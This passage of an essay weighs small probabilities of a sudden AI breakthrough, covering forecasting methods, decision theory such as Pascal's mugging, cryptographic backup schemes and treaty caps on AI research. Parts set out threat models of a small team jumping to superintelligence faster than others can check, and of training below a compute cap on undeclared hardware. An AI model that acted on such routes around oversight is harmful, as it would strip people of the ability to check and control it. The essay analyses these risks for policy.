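| Will the gain be too large for others to match or check in time? | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
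| **All five** | **0.013%** | **0.4%** | **13%** |

Few people could confidently explain why 0.3 is better than 0.15 or 0.6, yet the high total is about a thousand times the low one.

Moderate answers are enough to reach Greenblatt's 3 percent. His event requires superintelligence but doesn't require that others fail to respond, so the question about decisiveness doesn't apply. Without that question, the middle column gives 0.5 × 0.3³, or about 1.4 percent. Raising each 0.3 to 0.39 gives 3 percent.

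With a starting value of 1/3,000, Davidson's rule gives 0.3 percent over ten years, close to the middle result. This agreement is weak support for either number, because both depend on starting values chosen by judgement.

### Linked steps and overlooked routes

Treating linked steps as independent can make the result far too low. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that intelligence rests on one simple algorithm. If it does, the answer is 0.8 for existence and 0.6 for each later question. If it doesn't, the answers are 0.4 and 0.2. The averages are 0.5 and 0.3, as in the middle column, so someone who considers one question at a time will still calculate 0.4 percent. The correct result is

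0.25 × 0.8 × 0.6⁴ + 0.75 × 0.4 × 0.2⁴ ≈ 2.6 percent.

It is more than six times as high because each yes is evidence for the simple algorithm, which makes a yes to the next question more likely. By the fifth question, the correct probability of a yes is 0.58 rather than 0.3.

Links between the steps can also lower the result. Someone who considers that cheap hardware also helps rivals might cut their estimate for decisiveness from 0.3 to 0.1, which would lower the total from 0.4 percent to about 0.14 percent. People who find the scenario persuasive can easily miss this because they may treat evidence for one step, such as the existence of the cortex, as evidence for every step.

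Sceptics are more likely to overlook other routes to a breakthrough. The table covers a technique that works on existing hardware, but a large company could also make a decisive jump with a new cluster. Greenblatt describes a route that may not need a new idea. He estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute currently improves language models by about one standard deviation of human ability. If that gain rose to between four and six standard deviations near human level, AI could pass through the whole human range in months, or perhaps weeks.

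Ten independent routes with a 0.4 percent chance each would have a combined chance of about 4 percent, but real routes overlap. Weak early versions of one new method might alert people to several others, and two teams that find the same algorithm count as one route. The total chance is therefore probably higher than the chance for the most obvious route but lower than the sum of the chances for every route someone can list.

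### Ideas that people will not describe

Some people say they know of a dangerous technique but refuse to explain it. In one online discussion, a commenter who works with language models predicted that about one breakthrough might close half the remaining distance to human-level AI. The commenter claimed to know where to look and to have a research plan worth spending $20,000 on, but withheld the details for fear of helping someone build it. In his interview, Byrnes also declined to discuss how the next paradigm might work, saying that people aren't ready for it.

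Keeping quiet can be reasonable, because publishing an idea that works and takes few resources to try could give it to thousands of groups at once. Others in the discussion complained that nobody can refute an idea they haven't seen. They also pointed out that, by the commenter's own account, several groups were already working on it, including at least one leading laboratory. The commenter replied that a few laboratories having a technique is very different from everyone on the internet having it. That is a fair reason for silence, but it also means the idea is not hidden from the people most able to use it.

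Such testimony is weak evidence because so many people overrate their own ideas. Suppose one AI researcher in 10,000 has an idea that would work, half of the researchers with such an idea would hint at it, and 2 percent of the rest would sincerely but mistakenly do the same. Every 10,000 researchers would then produce an average of 0.5 correct hints and about 200 mistaken ones, so a hint would have about a 1 in 400 chance of being right. If experts could examine the ideas and reject 90 percent of the bad ones and none of the good ones, a surviving idea would have about a 1 in 40 chance of being right. A secret idea has not been through that review, and the commenter expected to be wrong about the details.

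Undisclosed techniques do exist. OpenAI reportedly had a prototype of its reasoning models by November 2023, about ten months before it released one. Anyone who dismissed rumours of it in that period was wrong to do so, although the technique fell far short of a decisive jump.

People with a secret idea can make their claims about it more credible without revealing it. The commenter had written down specific predictions and stored them privately, which helps guard against self-deception but gives nobody else a reason for confidence. Publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that lets others check later that nobody has changed it, would be better. The predictions need a deadline, and the author must commit to revealing all of them, because otherwise someone could publish hashes of a hundred guesses and reveal only the one that came true. A few trusted experts could also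 review the idea in confidence.

### How many questions it takes to check a small probability

If nobody makes a sudden breakthrough in the next ten years, that will hardly show whether 1 percent or 3 percent was the better estimate. Telling which is better requires the outcomes of many similar forecasting questions.

Suppose one forecaster gives 1 percent to every event on a long list and another gives 3 percent. Each event that happens multiplies the odds in favour of the second forecaster by 3. Each event that doesn't happen multiplies them by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. If 3 percent is correct, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by

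0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.0132

per question. Starting from even odds, it takes ln 20/0.0132, or about 230 independent questions, to reach odds of 20 to 1. We would then expect about seven of the events to have happened, compared with two or three if 1 percent were correct. If 1 percent is correct, reaching 20 to 1 in favour of the first forecaster takes longer still, about 325 questions.

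Ordinary scoring methods give nearly the same score to forecasts of 1 percent and 3 percent. The Brier score is the square of the gap between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 3 percent, someone who says 1 percent does only 0.0004 points worse per question, on average, than someone who says 3 percent.

The separate steps are easier to test than the overall forecast, because there will never be 230 independent chances for a small team to build superintelligence. About 16 questions are enough to distinguish a probability of 0.3 from one of 0.6 at odds of 20 to 1. For example, as new AI methods appear, forecasters could predict whether a weaker version of each will have attracted wide attention a year before the method becomes important. The results could show that someone's general view about advance warning is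 badly wrong, though they wouldn't show how an unprecedented technique would behave.

AI systems could now supply the forecasts cheaply. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters match or beat the best people on traditional questions. About a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. Every step after the first in the five-question method is conditional. More forecasts also don't help without more outcomes to score them against, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

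### The record up to October 2026

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress so far. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still predicted slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

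Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94 percent by September. Most forecasters expected AI to complete software tasks that take people three hours, with 80 percent reliability, by the end of the year. It did so in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which looked about right in October.

The worst forecasting errors were about famous mathematical problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve one was about 2054. Todd gave AI a 7 percent chance of doing so by December 2027. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and in September it solved one. Lifland and colleagues were similarly surprised by the speed-up from AI that METR's report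 implied for November, since even the most aggressive version of their model had given it a probability of less than 4 percent.

These misses suggest that forecasters' small probabilities for rapid AI progress have been too low, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The 7 and 5 percent forecasts were about nearly the same event, so they count as one surprise. Even perfect forecasts would also leave some surprises. Among 60 independent events that each had a 5 percent chance, about three should happen.

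Other groups of forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a 2025 survey in which people predicted measures related to the automation of AI research. Their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Some predictions overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65 percent of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, and later revised this to about 75 percent.

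Todd's review doesn't test anyone's probability for a hidden technique, because none of the predictions was about a neglected method suddenly overtaking the leading ones. Todd attributes many of his own errors to doubt about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and a forecaster can badly underestimate a trend without missing any breakthrough. The questions also weren't independent, since faster overall progress raises scores on many benchmarks at once. Dozens of misses may therefore amount to only a few separate pieces of evidence.

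It isn't clear whether the record should raise or lower Greenblatt's 3 percent estimate. If AI progresses faster than expected, researchers can search more widely for new methods, which makes a discovery more likely. But the small team would also have less time, because Greenblatt's event requires it to succeed before a larger group creates powerful AI.

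## When a small probability should change a decision

In January 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard learned that uranium atoms split in two when they absorb a neutron. If the fragments released neutrons too, a chain reaction might make a bomb possible. Szilard wanted physicists to keep this from Germany. Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" when Isidor Rabi of Columbia University put the case to him at Szilard's request.

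Rabi and Szilard went to Fermi's office to ask why. Szilard recalls in his "Reminiscences", printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, that Fermi said there was only a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by that, and Fermi said 10 percent. Rabi answered that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". He said he would get excited if a doctor gave him a 10 percent chance of dying of pneumonia.

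People who worry about AI like this story, and *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, retells it. The story persuades partly because the bomb worked, but Rabi's objection would have been just as good if uranium had turned out to release no neutrons. The people in the room disagreed about what followed from the 10 percent estimate, not about the estimate itself. According to Szilard, both he and Fermi wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought that meant playing down the possibility, in effect treating 10 percent as zero, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking every precaution, in effect treating 10 percent as certainty.

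Cost-benefit analysis gives sensible advice about ordinary small risks, but it can give absurd advice about vanishingly small ones if the stakes are high enough. A ten percent chance is an ordinary small risk. So is the chance of a house fire, which most owners insure against even though it happens to fewer than one home in a hundred each year. A stranger's chance of guessing a 128-bit encryption key is vanishingly small.

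### The break-even probability

Suppose a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss L. A precaution costs C and would prevent a fraction r of the loss. On average it saves p × r × L, so it is worth taking if

p × r × L > C.

The break-even probability is the value of p at which the two sides are equal:

p* = C / (r × L).

For example, a government might consider spending $1 billion on preparations for a decisive jump in AI. If the jump would cause $10 trillion of damage and the preparations would prevent 5 percent of it, or $500 billion, the break-even probability is 1/500, or 0.2 percent. At Greenblatt's 3 percent for the small-team scenario, the preparations would prevent $15 billion of damage on average. At 0.013 percent, the low result from the five questions, they would prevent only $65 million on average, far less than they cost.

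The preparations are justified whether the probability is 2 percent or 5 percent, because both are far above the break-even point of 0.2 percent. But the government needs to know how well the preparations would work. If they would prevent only 0.5 percent of the damage, the break-even probability rises to 2 percent, and a forecast of 3 percent barely justifies them. People argue much more about the probability than about how much damage the preparations would prevent, though the same percentage error in either has the same effect.

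A cheap test can be worthwhile even when the full precaution is not. At a probability of 0.1 percent, the government in this example should not spend the $1 billion. But if a perfect test could show whether the jump was coming, the government would spend the money only when needed, gaining an average of 0.001 × ($500 billion − $1 billion), or about $499 million. The test is therefore worth buying at any price up to that amount.

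Szilard's test cost $2,000. The wealthy friends he approached first asked how sure he was that it would work, but the experiment was meant to find that out. An inventor with less money lent him enough to rent a gram of radium. On 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn needed one afternoon to see the neutrons. Nobody can run such a test for a hidden technique, because nobody knows what to measure. Searching for the technique might also produce the jump that the searchers meant to warn about.

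The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the human species. He is criticizing a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday.

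The slogan is a good answer to anyone who dismisses a disaster merely because it is unlikely, but it leaves out C. Airlines can reach one in 10 million partly because they can afford the precautions, and the same standard might rule out a technology whose precautions cost more. The slogan also doesn't settle what to do when people disagree about p. Price recounts that NASA's managers aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100 launches. Any precaution with a break-even probability between those figures would have looked wasteful to the managers and necessary to the engineers.

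### Pascal's mugging

If L can be as large as anyone likes, p* can be as small as anyone likes, and a big enough claim justifies any expense. Bostrom turned this into a story in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), using a name and a problem from a blog post that Yudkowsky wrote in 2007. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth about one happy day. In return he promises to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is

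10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days,

so he hands over the wallet. If Pascal had named a smaller probability, the mugger could have promised more.

Hanson suggested that the probability should fall as the promise grows. If a mugger claims power over a trillion people, at most a tiny share of them can decide what happens to the rest, so you should doubt that you are in that position. If the chance of affecting N people is at most one in N, the expected number affected is at most one, so the mugger could not win by inflating the number. But this reply works less well for Bostrom's version, in which all the extra days go to Pascal himself.

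Another proposal is to ignore any probability below some threshold. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 will die within a day, since such men don't worry about it. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), but his own threshold is far lower, at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. He argues that people who always maximise expected value can needlessly end up poor and close to death, for example by repeatedly giving in to muggers who promise enormous but very improbable rewards, as in the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging.

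When people ignore probabilities below a threshold, their decisions can depend on how finely they divide the possibilities. A 3 percent chance of disaster is well above Buffon's threshold, but if the disaster could happen in 1,000 equally likely ways, each has a probability of 0.003 percent, and someone who considered them separately would ignore them all. Small risks also add up. If a city's residents make 100,000 choices a year that each have a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing somebody, about five people die each year, even though every choice falls below the threshold. Defenders of thresholds can answer that the threshold applies to the total, but then they need a rule for which risks to add together.

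### Why no rule avoids the problem

In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas prove that every way of weighing tiny probabilities of enormous value has some unwelcome consequence. They imagine that you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent, which looks like a good trade. The next ticket gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and each later one multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²², so you will almost certainly get no extra years.

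There are only three ways to judge this sequence:

- The last ticket really is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call this view reckless.
- At some point a trade stops being an improvement, even though it lowers the chance only slightly and could multiply the reward by any amount. They call this view timid.
- Each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first. "Better than" is then not transitive, which most people find hard to accept.

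A timid view can seem less sensible once it is written as a formula. Suppose n extra years are worth n/(n + 100), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. You would then accept five trades, which bring you to 100,000 years, and refuse the sixth however many years it offered, because the tenth of a percent of probability you would give up is now worth more to you than any number of extra years.

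Ignoring probabilities below a threshold is another timid view, and a low threshold hardly helps. With Monton's threshold, you would still make about 35,000 trades before your chance of living fell below 1 in 2 quadrillion. With Buffon's, you would stop after about 9,200 trades, left with a 1 in 10,000 chance of living. A threshold high enough to prevent this would mean ignoring risks that people clearly should not ignore.

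The absurd implications of the expected-value rule aren't enough to refute it, because every alternative has absurd implications too. But they do mean that nobody can appeal to the rule as plain common sense when the probability is one in a quadrillion.

### The dismal theorem

Economists have faced a version of this problem in climate policy. Martin Weitzman's dismal theorem, published in 2009, combines a heavy tail with the assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are. In the usual formula, the value of a little extra consumption is C^(−η), where C is consumption as a fraction of today's and η sets how quickly that value falls as consumption rises. With η = 2, extra consumption is worth 10,000 times as much as now if C drops to 1 percent, and 100 million times as much if it drops to 0.01 percent.

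Suppose the logarithm of future consumption has a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has the kind of tail that comes from not knowing the true spread. Far out in that tail, a fall twice as large on the logarithmic scale is about 16 times less likely. Going from 1 percent to 0.01 percent of today's level therefore divides the probability by 16 but multiplies the value of extra consumption by 10,000. Worse outcomes contribute more and more to the average value, which is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that society should give up almost everything it has today to guarantee a little consumption in the future. A normal distribution gives a finite average because its tail shrinks fast enough to outweigh the rising value of extra consumption.

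Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. He thought a limit on how bad the worst outcome can be would remove it, but that nobody knows where to set that limit and that the answer depends heavily on where it is set.

William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the value of extra consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. People don't behave as if the second condition were true, since they accept tiny risks of death for small conveniences. When Nordhaus tested extreme cases in his own model, a catastrophe required high climate sensitivity, severe damage from warming and a failure to respond with policy, all at once.

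Nordhaus seems right about the infinity and Weitzman about the limit. In the example above, moving the worst outcome from 1 percent of today's consumption to 0.01 percent raises the contribution of the far tail several hundredfold, and we can't determine from observing the economy which figure to use. The same problem affects any calculation about AI that includes human extinction. If one person counts only the people now alive and another adds every future generation, their break-even probabilities could differ by a factor of a million or more.

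### Whether a few percent is small enough to worry about

The paradoxes concern probabilities far below those that forecasters have published for sudden AI breakthroughs.

| Probability | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 10% | Fermi's estimate for a chain reaction |
| 3% | Greenblatt's estimate for a small team's sudden jump to superintelligence |
| 0.2% | The break-even point in the $1 billion example |
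| 0.013% | The low result from the five questions |
| 0.01% | Buffon's threshold |
| 1 in 10 million | A serious accident on one commercial flight, by Price's estimate |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion | Monton's threshold |
| 1 in 10 quadrillion | The mugger's promise |

Greenblatt's 3 percent is 300 times Buffon's threshold, which is already very high compared with the risks that airlines work to reduce. Nobody needs an unusual theory of rational choice to justify spending money on a 3 percent risk. Price makes the same point against people who compare worries about AI with Pascal's mugging, arguing that the probabilities experts claim are very far from tiny. That reply depends on accepting the experts' figures. The low result from the five questions is barely above Buffon's threshold, and halving one answer again would bring it below.

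A forecaster's 3 percent estimate also rests on much weaker evidence than a doctor's 10 percent, which comes from the records of other patients. But weak evidence matters less when the estimate is far from the break-even point. In the $1 billion example, Greenblatt's figure could be 15 times too high before the decision changed.

Even if a disaster has a 3 percent probability, one researcher's work might lower that probability by only one in a billion. If every such researcher ignored all tiny probabilities, they would all stop, and no one would reduce the risk. It makes more sense to ask whether the whole effort is worthwhile, and then whether one more person would contribute their share.

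The same problem can return a second way, through L, the size of the loss. If the loss is unlimited, a 3 percent risk justifies any sacrifice, just as a one in a quadrillion risk does. People who put the risk from AI at a few percent avoid the objection to tiny probabilities, but they still have to assign a finite value to what might be lost. Otherwise, none of their other goals would affect the decision.

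### Possibilities that point in both directions

Another objection is that countless other possibilities can't be ruled out either. An undiscovered technique might make AI dangerous overnight, but another might make it safe, or cure most cancers. A precaution against the first could prevent or delay the others. If the good and bad possibilities cancel out, or nobody can tell whether they do, they give no guidance.

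This is a strong objection to Pascal's mugger. Nothing in his story makes it likelier that he will reward people who pay than that he will punish them, so the two promises may cancel. Whether it works elsewhere depends on the precaution. Let q be the probability of a beneficial technique, B its value, and s the share of that value that the precaution would forfeit. The precaution is then worth taking if

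p × r × L − q × s × B > C.

Equally likely and equally large benefits and losses cancel out only if a precaution reduces both by the same amount. Suppose p and q are both 3 percent and L and B are both $10 trillion. A ban on research that prevents a fifth of the loss and forfeits a fifth of the benefit has no net benefit, even if the ban itself costs nothing. The $1 billion of preparations still saves $15 billion on average, because an emergency plan doesn't prevent beneficial discoveries such as a cure for cancer.

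If a ban delays a useful discovery by ten years, society loses ten years of benefits but gets the later ones, while a disaster that ends civilisation removes everything that would have come after it. But the loss from a delay is permanent for anyone who dies in those ten years of a disease the discovery could have treated, and most discoveries so far have done more good than harm. This is a reason to favour precautions against permanent losses, but not to assume that every delay is harmless.

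People can take unlikely disasters seriously without being paralyzed by the need for a separate plan for each one. They can begin by ranking precautions by p × r × L / C, the average saving per dollar, and fund them in that order until the money runs out. Many possibilities will never come near the top, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities can't add up to more than 1, so most entries in a list of thousands must have very low probabilities.

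One precaution can also protect against many dangers that nobody has described. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, too fast for institutions that learn by trial and error. They suggest measures that would help with many kinds of surprises, such as AI tools for collective decisions and early work on new institutions. These measures are hard to evaluate because nobody can estimate r for an unnamed problem with much confidence, but they can be valuable even if nobody has guessed the right technique.

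### A second scheme on different mathematics

Cryptographers routinely do this kind of preparation. Knodel (2026) writes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that cryptography is "designed around the possibility of its own obsolescence".

In August 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, published ML-KEM, its main standard for agreeing on secret keys in a way that should resist quantum computers. Its security depends on the difficulty of problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points with extra algebraic structure. In March 2025 NIST chose a backup, HQC, which is based on error-correcting codes (NIST, 2025). Nobody had found a serious weakness in ML-KEM, but Dustin Moody, the mathematician who leads the project, said a fallback was essential in case one appeared. SIKE, which researchers broke in an hour in 2022, had been a candidate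 in the same round of NIST's contest as HQC.

The drawbacks of having HQC as a backup are moderate. It needs more computing than ML-KEM, so NIST still recommends ML-KEM for general use, and specialists have to spend years writing and checking a second standard. Suppose the backup costs $100 million, a broken key exchange would cause $1 trillion of damage, and the backup would prevent half of it. The backup is then worthwhile if the chance of a break is above 1 in 5,000. After SIKE was broken, few cryptographers would put the chance of ML-KEM being broken over several decades that low.

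On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an internal Claude model, that attacks some of the problems behind ML-KEM. It exploits the algebraic structure that makes ML-KEM efficient. The algorithm is much faster than earlier attacks on very large keys, but far slower on the keys people use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a review group of cryptographers, estimates that attacking the smallest version of ML-KEM would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The group expects the attack to improve, but doesn't know whether any improvement will threaten real systems. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

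Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST kept its confidence in the standards and urged people to adopt them faster. That is consistent with wanting a backup. A much smaller quantum computer would break older methods such as RSA, so waiting for a perfect replacement would be riskier than using ML-KEM now.

The backup, however, is not ready. NIST planned to finish the HQC standard in 2027, and Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) notes that it was still incomplete in early December. Once the standard is finished, organizations must still adopt it. NIST estimates that past changes of cryptographic method took 10 to 20 years, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026). If a method can fail within a month, as SIKE did,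 people who start preparing a replacement after the failure will be exposed for a decade or more.

A backup also helps only once somebody knows that the first scheme has failed. If someone finds an attack and keeps it secret, nobody switches. Attackers can also record encrypted traffic today and read it once they have a method. A hybrid combines two schemes so that an attacker must break both. It protects people from the start, even against an attack they have never heard of, but everyone has to run two schemes all the time. CIRG recommends hybrids built on different mathematics, systems that let operators replace a scheme quickly, and more standards of diverse design "even at some cost in efficiency".

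Secret attacks are a realistic concern. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency and other US agencies warned that recent AI discoveries affected the security of systems in use. Mowshowitz writes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that unpublished advances at OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the lattice papers, prompted the warnings. Outsiders had to decide what to replace without knowing what the companies had found.

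The second scheme can weaken too. Classic McEliece, an older scheme that also uses error-correcting codes, lost some of its security margin in 2026. Ivezic's *Classic McEliece* (2026) reports that researchers now estimate that recovering a key takes less computation than claimed, though no practical attack exists, and that the German security agency BSI advises against new deployments. This weakness may not apply to HQC, which uses codes differently. Even a small design difference can sometimes protect a scheme. Cryptography Engineering's *Summary of the HAWK attack* explains that an attack on the signature scheme HAWK relied on a symmetry in the number system its designers had chosen. The attack does not work on Falcon, a closely related scheme with a different design.

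Backups and hybrids avoid most of the objections in this section. They take so few resources that they are justified even at probabilities far above anyone's threshold for ignoring a risk, and the calculation works with an ordinary, finite loss. They give up almost no benefit, so possible good surprises don't offset the case for guarding against bad ones. They also don't require anyone to describe the attack in advance. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) puts the burden of proof on people who want to drop a widely used safeguard that takes few resources. They should say how rarely it would be needed, justify that number, and explain why it is low enough.

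False alarms still do harm. Rumours about Anthropic's papers alarmed cryptocurrency investors for days, and the head of one software firm called the result a "nothingburger" that had scared people for no reason. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, thought the research very significant but asked why Anthropic had let an "uncontrolled fear cycle" develop. Companies could avoid much of that harm by saying sooner which systems are safe.

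### Treaty limits on algorithmic research

Proposals for an international halt to advanced AI usually start with computing power, because inspectors can count chips and find large data centres. MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took, and put runs above 10²² under supervision. Owners would have to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips.

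A new technique could defeat such a cap. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a run at the legal limit achieves ten times as much after about two years. Inspectors could respond to gradual progress by lowering the limit, but they would have no time to respond to a sudden jump. The technique Byrnes expects would need about 2 × 10²² operations. Sixteen H100s at 40 percent of their peak speed would perform that many in about five weeks, so a group could train the system on hardware it never had to declare. A cap might also make the discovery more likely, because researchers who can't buy more chips have more reason to look for more efficient algorithms.

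The draft therefore also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify, including work on more efficient training. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also want to make it illegal to publish more powerful and efficient AI methods, and they give the transformer as an example of what such papers can lead to.

These limits cost far more than a second encryption standard. More efficient methods also make AI cheaper for medicine and science, and the line between banned research and ordinary computer science would be hard to draw. Suppose the limits cost the world $600 billion a year for ten years, would prevent a fifth of the loss from a decisive jump, and that loss is $1,000 trillion, a little under ten years of world output. The break-even probability is then

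$6 trillion / (0.2 × $1,000 trillion) = 3 percent.

These figures are invented, but they show that the case for research limits depends on the forecast much more than the case for a backup scheme does. A backup scheme is worth having even if a fatal attack is very unlikely. The research limits are worthwhile if the probability is 5 percent but not if it is 1 percent, and forecasters can't settle which is right. Supporters can lower the break-even point by counting future generations in the loss, but then the case depends on how large a loss they allow. The limits also give up many beneficial discoveries, so the objection about cancelling possibilities applies to them in full. Their supporters' best reply is that people could make those discoveries later but could not undo a disaster.

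The draft would also be hard to enforce, because a few people with an idea are easier to hide than a chip factory, and it relies partly on measures such as interviews with researchers. Physicists tried to withhold results voluntarily in 1939. Szilard persuaded Fermi to delay publishing the evidence for neutrons, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris announced the same result in *Nature* on 18 March. Fermi then wanted to publish everything. Szilard argued for continued silence, because the Americans would see Joliot's results while Joliot would not see theirs. The head of the department decided to publish, partly because Rabi believed the secret had already reached Illinois, though Szilard had told one colleague there, who had promised to keep it.

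Secrecy worked better once the war was under way. In 1940 Fermi agreed to withhold a measurement of how weakly pure graphite absorbs neutrons. German physicists, whose own measurements misled them about graphite, relied on scarce heavy water instead, and many historians think this slowed them down. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.
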